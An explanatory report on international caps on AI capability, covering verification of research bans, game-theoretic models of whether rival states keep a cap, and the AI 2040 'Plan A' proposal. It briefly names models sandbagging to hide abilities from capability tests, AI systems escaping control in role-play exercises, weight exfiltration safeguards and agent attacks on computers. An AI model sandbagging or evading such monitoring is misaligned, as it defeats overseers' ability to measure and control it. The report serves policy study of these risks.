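Because better methods make a computing limit less effective over time, the draft treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or increase compliance, including rewards for informers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors, sting operations, and AI systems that review a company's code and report only violations.

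Experiments are much harder to detect than large training runs. About half of the new methods behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Researchers are easier to monitor, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. If the law banned this research, most of them would obey and investors would leave. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

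How much a research ban would help depends on how progress responds to effort. Suppose that the computation needed for a given ability now falls tenfold a year, and that a ban cuts research effort to 10% of its current level. If progress is proportional to effort, the computation needed then falls by a factor of only about 1.26 a year and takes 20 years to fall a hundredfold. If progress is proportional to the square root of effort, as Cotra assumes for research labour, the factor is about 2.1 and the same fall takes a little over six years. Either would be a large improvement on the two years it takes without a ban. But a mistake would be permanent, because governments can't make people forget a method the way they can seize chips. Barnett rates progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse.

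AI systems that do AI research would make such a ban much harder to enforce. An owner can copy them easily and run the smaller ones on ordinary computers, where inspectors would struggle to find them. Scher points out that people object less to constant surveillance of a machine than of a scientist, which would partly offset this difficulty. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its research by August 2026, so a treaty would probably have to cover research done by AI from the start.

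Scher, Thiergart and Barnett want governments to be able to halt AI development, so they have some reason to present a halt as enforceable. This makes them more credible when they describe most of the tools as unfinished and some of the gaps as unsolved.

### Combining the two kinds of cap

The draft treaty also uses performance tests, but not as the legal limit. Inspectors can ask for copies of a model during a monitored training run, and can pause the run if they see worrying abilities. They also test finished models to learn how much ability a given amount of computation now produces. If scores rise while computation stays the same, methods have improved, and the treaty's technical staff can propose a lower ceiling. In an emergency, they can lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the council has to agree.

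| | Performance cap | Input cap | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Test scores against a human standard | Chips, training runs and research | All of these, with scores used to adjust the ceiling |
| When they can act | Once a model exists, at least in part | Before training | Before, during and after training |
| Main ways around it | Sandbagging; new tools after approval | Hidden chips; more efficient methods | Hidden chips; sandbagging that delays a lower ceiling |
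| Effect of better methods | Developers reach the cap more cheaply | The same ceiling permits more ability | Regulators lower the ceiling if they notice in time |
| Match with human level | Direct, but only in the fields tested | Very rough | Closer, with a margin for error |

Combining capability tests with a computing limit reduces the damage from a misleading test. If a model hides some of its ability, the developer still can't legally train a much larger one. The computing limit also leaves inspectors fewer large models to examine, so they can spend more than 240 hours on each group of five. Neither measure works at a secret site, because inspectors can't count chips or test models they don't know about.

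Using both caps also restricts developers more than either cap alone, and monitoring adds further expense. A developer has to stop at whichever limit it reaches first, and regulators who can't predict a model's abilities would have to set the ceiling low enough to allow for surprises. Many models trained under such a ceiling would fall short of capable humans in fields where nobody meant to limit them.

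## When mutual caps hold without an outside enforcer

No court can make a nuclear power obey a cap, even if inspectors report that it has broken one. A cap shared by rival governments therefore has to be a *self-enforcing agreement*, which each party keeps because it is better off doing so. Whether a party is better off keeping the cap depends on how much it could gain by cheating, how soon the others would notice, and whether they could still do anything about it.

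### The four payoffs

Two rivals have agreed to the same cap, and each can keep it or go past it. Each then has four possible payoffs:

- T, for a breakout while the rival keeps the cap
- C, for restraint by both
- R, for a race between both
- S, for restraint while the rival races

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, gives a nuclear example. Building bombs costs a country 1, and a country that builds them alone takes 2 from its rival. The country that builds alone therefore gets 1 (T), and its rival gets −2 (S). If neither builds, each gets 0 (C), and if both build, each gets −1 (R). Building leaves a country 1 better off than not building, whatever the rival does, so both build and end up at −1, though both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call any game with the order T > C > R > S a prisoner's dilemma.

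Whether AI fits this pattern depends largely on how dangerous racing is. Gan builds the payoffs from the value a country puts on surviving (Y), the extra value of controlling how AI turns out (Z), and the costs of developing AI (c) or pausing (d). The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both kinds of value is p₀ if neither country races, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. Countries that both race or both pause expect half the control each:

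C = (1 − p₀)(Y + Z/2) − d

T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c

R = (1 − p₂)(Y + Z/2) − c

S = (1 − p₁)Y − d

Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4, c at 0.8 and d at 0.2. The top row of the table also uses Gan's risks, and the other rows change only the risks.

| Risk if neither, one or both race | T | C | R | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 40% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10%, 40%, 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Restraint is stable if each side trusts the other |
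| 10%, 40%, 70% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Restraint pays whatever the rival does |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Breaking out pays, and answering a breakout doesn't |

If one country racing is as dangerous as two, at 40%, breaking out yields less than mutual restraint, so neither country wants to cheat on a rival that complies. But a country that expects its rival to race will still race, because racing then yields 1.0 and keeping the cap yields only 0.4. With these numbers, a country does better by keeping the cap if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to comply.

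### Whether a shared danger restrains rivals

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result with a simpler model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, cooperation becomes more stable once countries believe the downsides of rushing outweigh the advantage of being first, although they may still rush.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be. In their model, a state that races is more likely to reach superintelligence first, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system. Take two equally matched states, a contest in which the loser gets nothing, and little uncertainty about what winning requires. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of an eventual safe win. A state that races alone wins about 82% of the time. If a safe win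 is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs L, racing alone pays

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15L),

which is more than 0.5 unless L is at least about 1.6. Above that level, restraint is stable between states that trust each other. Above about 8.9, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

A government that thinks losing control of AI could end its country would presumably put L well above 1.6. But a pause in this model only delays the contest, so both states can still hope to win it safely later, which a permanent cap would rule out. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Two members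 of the team, including Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger will not stop a race under way. If the rival is going to deploy dangerous AI anyway, staying out does not protect a country from the result. Gan's formulas show how this works. If a second racer adds no risk, so that p₁ and p₂ both equal p, the gain from racing against a racing rival is

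R − S = (1 − p)Z/2 − (c − d).

Y has dropped out, so the gain is the same however much a country values its survival.

The same cancellation does not occur when a country decides whether to break an agreement that its rival is keeping. Cheating then greatly increases the danger of catastrophe, so a country that values survival more has more to lose by cheating. Fear of catastrophe is therefore better at preserving a cap than at getting racing countries to adopt one. It can still help end a race if each additional racer makes catastrophe more likely.

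A government may also care mainly about its position relative to its rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. A country that slows down alone becomes less secure. If ψ is 1, two equal countries are as secure when both race as when both stop, so the whole benefit of a mutual cap must come from lower risk and saved money. In Gan's example, a cap is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, with 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs.

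### How soon the others must notice

In a prisoner's dilemma, a single round gives neither side a reason to comply. Governments would make the choice again every month, however, and could respond to cheating by racing too. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. It is lower for an impatient government, or one that expects the contest to end soon. A government that always complies gets

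C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

If the others take k months to discover cheating and then race for good, a cheater gets T for k months and R from then on:

T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + Rδ^k/(1 − δ).

Complying pays at least as much if C ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Rδ^k, which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

Gan's payoffs are for the outcome of a whole contest, not monthly income, but they can illustrate the formula because only the ratio matters. The right side is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. If δ is 0.9 a month, the others have to discover cheating within about 10 months. That limit rises to 22 months if δ is 0.95 and falls to 5 months if δ is 0.8.

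With a δ of 0.9 a month, a government values a payoff a year away at only 28% of the same payoff today. That is quite impatient, but a government might discount the future this steeply if it faced an election or expected AI to settle the contest soon.

The formula assumes that a cheater loses its advantage as soon as the others start racing, which may be false for AI. If a secret programme can gain a decisive lead in six months, discovering it in the tenth month is too late, however much both sides value the future.

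### How growing computing power shortens an agreement

Gan's agreement game addresses this problem with a *response window*, the time a party has to answer a breakout before it loses its position. In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind it agree to stop advancing for 36 months. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up, which is 12 months at the start, minus any delay before the leader can restart. If the leader cheats, Gan assumes a window of 12 months.

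Both countries pay for monitoring. If one cheats, inspectors discover it at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). A cheater who escapes discovery gets T, and one whom the inspectors catch in time gets R. Complying pays at least as much if

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

With Gan's payoffs, ξ is about 0.38. A 12-month window therefore requires an m of about 0.032.

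Each country must also prefer the agreement, including its monitoring costs, to racing. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27m and each gains 1.5 from mutual restraint, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. That maximum is just enough to deter a breakout when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

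The time a cheating follower would need to catch up shrinks even while every country complies. Gan assumes that the countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that starts cheating after two years is as far behind as it was on the first day, but it has sixteen times as much computing power, so it catches up much sooner.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
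|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Restraint stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, about halfway through the planned pause.

That date depends heavily on the assumptions. Restraint lasts until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but no agreement is possible even at the start if it costs twice as much. The date comes earlier, at month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart or if computing power doubles every three months. It comes later, at month 25.5, if both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, because cooperation then becomes safer and more valuable.

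A cap on ability alone therefore leaves the parties with less and less time to react. In Gan's equations, that time would stop shrinking if the parties also froze their computing power. Better training methods could still shorten it, because a secret programme would then need fewer chips.

The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values chosen for survival and control. In the example, any overtaking by the follower also counts as a serious loss. But in Gan's simulated 36-month halt, the leader falls behind and still wins the race after it restarts. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead by the follower is dangerous in itself.

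Deterrence in this model also falls well short of safety. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that makes cheating unattractive on average would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, so an attempt would have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would take an m of about 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for.

Higher risks can even make an agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, while a full 36-month pause carries a 2.3% chance. At those levels, a leader that discovered the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and restraint is then worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

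Even when all the conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by stopping alone. The model shows that restraint can last under some conditions, but not that governments would choose it.

### Inspections that expose secrets

Gan counts monitoring as an ordinary expense. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this expense is usually trivial compared with the cost of weapons and war. The main obstacle to arms control, in their view, is that inspections reveal more than compliance. A government must let inspectors see enough to reassure its rival, but not so much that the rival could use the information to attack or get ahead of it.

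In their model, rivals could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, even about a weapon that one side could build quickly and that would decide a war. With good enough inspections, the other side would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. Until then, both would save the cost of the arms race. If inspections also expose other secrets, there may be no level of access that satisfies both sides.

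Iraq is their clearest case. It had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 and had no weapons to hide, yet it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. Saddam had good reason to fear the inspectors, because the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

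Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. The naval treaties needed no inspectors because spies could see a battleship under construction. The missile treaty of 1987 shows that negotiators can sometimes limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed more limited access, and a sensor at a Soviet factory could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

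AI looks like a difficult case for mutual caps. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' records and military software, all on the same kind of chip. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so hard to separate.

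Gan's example gives a rough idea of how little exposure of secrets would be enough to prevent an agreement. After accounting for monitoring, each country is 0.64 better off at the start of the pause than it would be in a race. If inspections also exposed secrets worth more than that to either country, that country would refuse to sign.

Coe and Vaynman name three things that could help: an inspectorate that both sides trust to report only violations, better ways of watching from outside, and more open societies. Methods that need no access to code, such as limiting the cables between chips, would also expose less. Trust in an inspectorate is hard to establish after Iraq, where the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams.

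### Unequal rivals and additional ones

The side that is ahead has more time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up much sooner, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement between them is possible at the original price of monitoring, but one could at least begin if that price were halved.

If the two countries are also equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is harmless. Restraint lasts until month 12.4 if a lead becomes decisive only after 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never begins if six months is enough.

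However, a larger lead gives the trailing country less reason to sign. If the leader would get 55% of the control instead of half, whether the countries race or cooperate, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last month of restraint falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60% it falls to 2.9. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a leader that would win 80% of the time, whether both countries raced or both paused, will keep a mutual pause if its loss from a catastrophe would be even 4% of the value of a safe win. The follower will keep the pause only if its loss would be about 3.1 times that value.

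The trailing party is therefore the one that most needs an incentive, such as a larger share of the benefits. Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties is consistent with this, although politics and national pride also played a part.

The leader can promise not to exploit its position. The promise works if the leader would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. In Gan's example, the damage to its reputation would have to be worth at least 0.7, the difference between T and C. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary reputational damage would be large enough if advanced AI brought overwhelming power. Voters might not punish a political leader who broke a promise to a foreign adversary and won.

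Additional rivals make restraint harder. With three equal countries, each expects a third of the control under a cap or in a race, while a successful cheater still takes all of it. If the risks and costs stay the same, C falls to 1.9 and R to 0.6, while T stays at 3.2. The right side of the detection condition rises from 0.32 to 0.5, so with δ at 0.9, the others have 6 months to discover cheating instead of 10. Each country also has two others to watch instead of one. Where restraint depends on trust, a country that needs to be two-thirds sure that all five of its rivals will keep the cap has to be about 92% sure of each, if they choose independently.

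### When the rivals are companies

Companies can have the same incentives without a danger of catastrophe. In the earlier pricing example, two equal sellers each earn $4.50 for every million tokens the two sell between them. If one breaks a shared cap and gets one unit of value ahead at the same price, it earns $6.58 and the other earns $2.42. If developing the better model costs $1 on the same scale, T is 5.58, C is 4.50, R is 3.50 and S is 2.42, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With δ at 0.9 a month, the capped company would have to discover the breakout within 6 months for the cap to hold. If development costs more than about $2.08, breaking out no longer pays.

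Companies may find it easier than governments do to keep a mutual cap, because a rival that sells a stronger model reveals that it has broken the cap. A company that uses the model only for its own research can hide it for longer. Companies can also ask courts to enforce contracts and award damages. But an agreement among competitors to stop improving their products may break competition law, because it saves them money at their customers' expense. They would probably need a government's permission.

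Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. Making developers liable for the harm their systems cause lowers the reward for a reckless breakout, and making the winner share the prize lowers the reward for being first. In Gan's example, a cheater that had to give up about 22% of the value of control would gain nothing by cheating. A court might be able to make a company pay, but a country that had just gained decisive power over its rivals would have little reason to do so. Sharing between governments therefore works only if it happens before anyone wins. Liability has a similar weakness because nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, though Tan thinks the prospect of liability would still deter developers.

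Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and firms would agree on standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts, get help with the cost of compliance and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The same rewards would give companies a reason to keep to a cap, as long as they were worth more than the customers a company could win by exceeding it. But the cartel's standards are meant to make military systems recognisable, and would not by themselves limit how capable any system became.

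### Terms for leaving

A fixed end date creates a problem for any agreement that relies on future punishment. If everyone will race after month 60 anyway, and discovery takes 10 months, a party that starts cheating in month 51 loses nothing. Its rivals expect this and may cheat earlier, which gives it a reason to start even earlier. By this logic, the agreement could unravel from the end back to the beginning.

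Cheating late in a pause is less of a danger if too little time remains for it to work. In Gan's example, a follower that begins cheating after month 31.8 of the 36-month pause cannot catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. The possibility of renewal also discourages late cheating, because the cheater may lose a further period of cooperation.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on computing power, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke warns that developers confident that the agreement will expire could spend its final months preparing to race. Five years is more than three times as long as restraint lasts in Gan's main example, so monitoring would have to become cheaper or the limits stricter along the way.

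Most of the treaties Finke surveyed let a party leave early. The START nuclear treaty of 1991 required six months' notice, and its successor, New START, required three. Both allowed withdrawal only if extraordinary events had threatened a party's supreme interests, but each government judged that for itself. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and other states. When North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, many other members refused to recognise its withdrawal, but it still built nuclear weapons.

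Finke, who recommends four months' notice for AI, would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider could develop advanced AI.

A member that discovers cheating needs a faster way out than the notice period. In Gan's model, restraint requires that the follower take some minimum time to catch up, and any delay before the leader restarts raises that minimum. With four months' notice, the minimum would be 10.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that within the first six months of the pause. The agreement should let a member resume development immediately once inspectors confirm a breakout, and keep the notice period for members that want to leave for other reasons. The standard of proof matters because a false accusation could end the agreement as quickly as real cheating.

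### The conditions

A mutual cap without an outside enforcer is most likely to hold under these conditions:

1. Each party prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so C is greater than R. The gain has to cover the cost of monitoring and of any secrets that inspectors learn.
2. Each party expects the others to comply. Racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's game, and where restraint depends on trust, doubt about a rival is enough to restart the race.
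3. Either a breakout pays less than restraint, as it may if a single racer is dangerous enough, or the others discover it soon enough that δ^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).
4. The others would really respond. This requires R to be greater than S, and it fails in Gan's example when a race is too dangerous to rejoin.
5. The response window stays long enough, at least 6.89 months in Gan's main example. Growing computing power shortens it, so a lasting cap probably has to limit chips as well as ability.
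6. Inspectors can confirm compliance without learning secrets that a rival could exploit. The evidence is historical: Iraq resisted inspections that threatened its government, and the missile treaty succeeded after negotiators narrowed the access.
7. The trailing party gets enough from the agreement to stay in it. Both game models support this, and Japan's departure from the naval treaties is consistent with it.
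8. There are few parties, and no outsider can overtake them. In the three-country example, the time allowed for discovering cheating falls from 10 months to 6.
9. Members can respond to proven cheating at once, and late cheating can't win before the agreement ends. Both follow from the timing in Gan's model, and no AI agreement has yet tested them.

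## Proposals to hold every developer to the same ceiling

In July 2026 six researchers published *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's detailed plan for a cap that rival countries would share. In its year-by-year scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They then gradually raise a common limit on AI ability, pause in the mid-2030s when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and build superintelligence only in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030. The group calls this policy Plan A and recommends it, but does not predict that governments will adopt it.

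### How the common ceiling would work

The deal begins by pausing all training of new models. Training resumes in the early 2030s in monitored data centres, and the two governments raise the ceiling together and at the same rate. Existing companies still train and sell the models, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text.

Companies would also have to publish their training methods and a running record of what their research computers do. They could keep customers' conversations private and would not release the weights of their best models. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, defends this openness in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. If auditors came once a month, he says, a company could cheat as soon as they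 left, and experts might be needed to recognise dangerous work disguised as safety research. With a public record, every rival company and government would be watching all the time.

The proposal sets the ceiling at the level of top human experts, on the view that people could still control such systems and would gain a great deal from them. Guards would search everyone leaving the data centres, AI systems from rival companies would watch each other, and outside connections would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Vast numbers of these systems would then work on how to make a more capable AI safe. If control proved harder than expected, the proposal would set the pause at a lower level.

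*AI 2040* considers a complete stop, like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and calls it Plan S. It expresses sympathy for the plan but argues that even a well-run version could plausibly collapse within about a decade. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the reasoning that treaties don't last forever, so it is better to build superintelligence under good conditions than in a chaotic race after the treaty fails.

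### Finding the chips

To enforce the ceiling, each country has to know where the other's chips are. Auditors would make sure chipmakers sold only to licensed customers and trace older chips through sales records. The owners would then move all the chips to data centres the other country could inspect. 80,000 Hours puts the first round of monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion and says it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

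*Introducing Plan A* reports AI Futures Project's estimate that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. By Epoch AI's count, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten give a higher estimate of about a million untraced chips, which would be about 5% of the total.

Smuggling could also leave China unable to prove that it was complying with a deal, even if it wanted one, because its own government may not know where the smuggled chips are. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

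One paper considers what would happen if a government gathered all the hidden chips in a secret project, including a version in which China builds one underneath a hydroelectric power station. With 1.5% of the chips, the project would have about one sixty-sixth as much computing power as the monitored data centres. In the paper's view, AI progress depends heavily on computing power, and by its calculations the project would need more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway period in which AI builds better AI faster and faster.

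Kokotajlo also argues that people who fear a secret project should fear the current race even more. If a few hidden chips were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, a leading company with all its chips could do it in months. That is a good argument for Plan A over an open race, but it doesn't show that the secret project would be harmless.

A rising ceiling gives some protection, because the monitored companies can move ahead if they suspect that a hidden rival is gaining on them. But the hidden project would probably steal much of what they learned, so it would speed up too. The protection also weakens once the ceiling stops rising, and after a long enough pause the secret project would catch up. In the scenario the pause lasts roughly five years, but the authors would extend it indefinitely if nobody had worked out how to make superintelligence safe. *Additional research for Plan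 A* says that the authors' team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain.

### Why a capped economy could still grow fast

Raising and training a human expert takes decades, but a company can start another copy of an expert-level AI as soon as it has the chips. In the scenario, the AI workforce doubles once or twice a year. Robots build factories and more robots, so the supply of physical labour grows as well. By 2032–33 the economy is growing by about 85% a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, while the rest live well on a public dividend.

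Governments in the scenario eventually have to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, by capping total computing power and letting countries trade their shares. Otherwise a small difference in growth rates could restart the arms race. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years.

These forecasts are compatible with capping AI at expert level because most paid work needs only abilities that some people already have. They also depend on robots multiplying nearly as easily as software, and on factories getting land, materials and permits at the same pace. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, doubts the economic argument even if the technological one is right.

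Growth would be slower under a lower ceiling. One critic, commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement, proposes stopping general-purpose AI at about its 2026 level and letting it spread through the economy over 50 to 100 years. The critic thinks a pause at expert level leaves too small a margin before people lose control, and that most people wouldn't want to live in the world such a pause would produce. Kokotajlo expects that AI frozen at its July 2026 level would still change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years.

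### If the deal breaks down

The new chips that make a capped economy rich would also make a broken deal more dangerous, as growing computing power does in Gan's model. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so each hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day by 2040. A cheater could also use every training method that regulators had banned, since companies would have had to publish them all.

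Under one proposal, called "mutually assured compute destruction", each country's new chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. Each country would also build its new data centres where the rival could easily seize them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, the owners would presumably destroy their chips before the rival's troops arrived. This would return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, without either firing missiles at the other's home territory.

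Davidson doubts that a government would go through with this. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here restrain the country that is supposed to punish the cheater. If China shut down America's data centres, it would lose its own, and it might still lose the race, because the Americans could already have copied their improved model to safety. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheater from rebuilding, which by then would mean destroying most of the physical economy. A few days of hesitation could be too long. Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, but many governments would find that as alarming as the original problem.

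Kokotajlo accepts that the destruction would be enormously costly, and wants it to be, because otherwise countries would threaten it over tariffs. He thinks a government would still do it to prevent something it feared more. But leaders would have to stay convinced of the danger for a decade or longer, through several changes of president.

Davidson would instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centres. The disadvantages are that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that software improvements may produce systems whose reasoning people can't read. Davidson leans towards this approach but isn't sure of it.

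He also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. In the scenario, America's share of the world's computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, and China's rises from 8% to 20%. China would also have caught up on training methods. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would be much better placed to win than it is today.

### Doubts about the ceiling itself

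Even honest governments might struggle to agree on what the ceiling allows. Another commenter on the announcement imagines an Indian company whose new training data makes its model seem slightly cleverer, although the standard tests don't show it. India's regulator approves the change. The American agency is busy with other complaints, and by the time it raises the matter, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. No single step seems worth a diplomatic crisis. The commenter doubts that governments could more than halve the pace of software progress this way, and expects the companies most willing to bend the rules to gain an advantage.

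This critic would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines that equip them. If the deal failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry, which would leave time to negotiate again. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else were advancing, so a stricter common limit gives a successful cheater a larger advantage.

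Many people reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon, so they see no reason to make large sacrifices to delay it. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes this as the loudest objection. If they are right, the two governments would be giving up control over their own industries to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He still prefers Plan A to every alternative the group examined, with the possible exception of Plan S.

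The group has also run about 100 role-playing exercises on the future of AI. About ten began with both governments wanting a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the rest. In roughly two that failed, the players limited computing power without opening up the research. Scientists learned little about safety during the pause, a new American government lifted the limit, and AI escaped control in the race that followed. The players' choices are weak evidence about real governments, but the failure is plausible, because a cap only delays AI development, and the delay helps only if researchers can use it to study safety.

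### Slowing down without a ceiling

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not name a level at which AI should stop.

Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought they could learn a lot, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet.

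He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where there were legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while keeping their export controls on chips. According to Axios, OpenAI head Sam Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported his call for a slowdown.

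In November Amodei outlined a US law that would put some of this into practice. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new leading model, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators. The government could block training or release that posed an unacceptable risk. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

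A waiting period limits how fast developers can improve their models without capping how good the models may become. The power to block a model could work as a cap if the government used it on every model above a certain level, but Amodei intends it for particular unsafe models. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

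AI Futures Project replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports the outside evaluators and likes the waiting period, but considers it far too short. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle estimates from wide ranges, and they rest on assumptions that favor a longer delay: the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

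Anthropic's own measures would do less. It has promised to try a 14-day wait, which the model predicts would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up. Its six-week postponement of training for its next model would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

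The main disagreement is over how much time safety research needs, which nobody knows. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If it does take that long, America can't get enough time without an agreement that China also keeps. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

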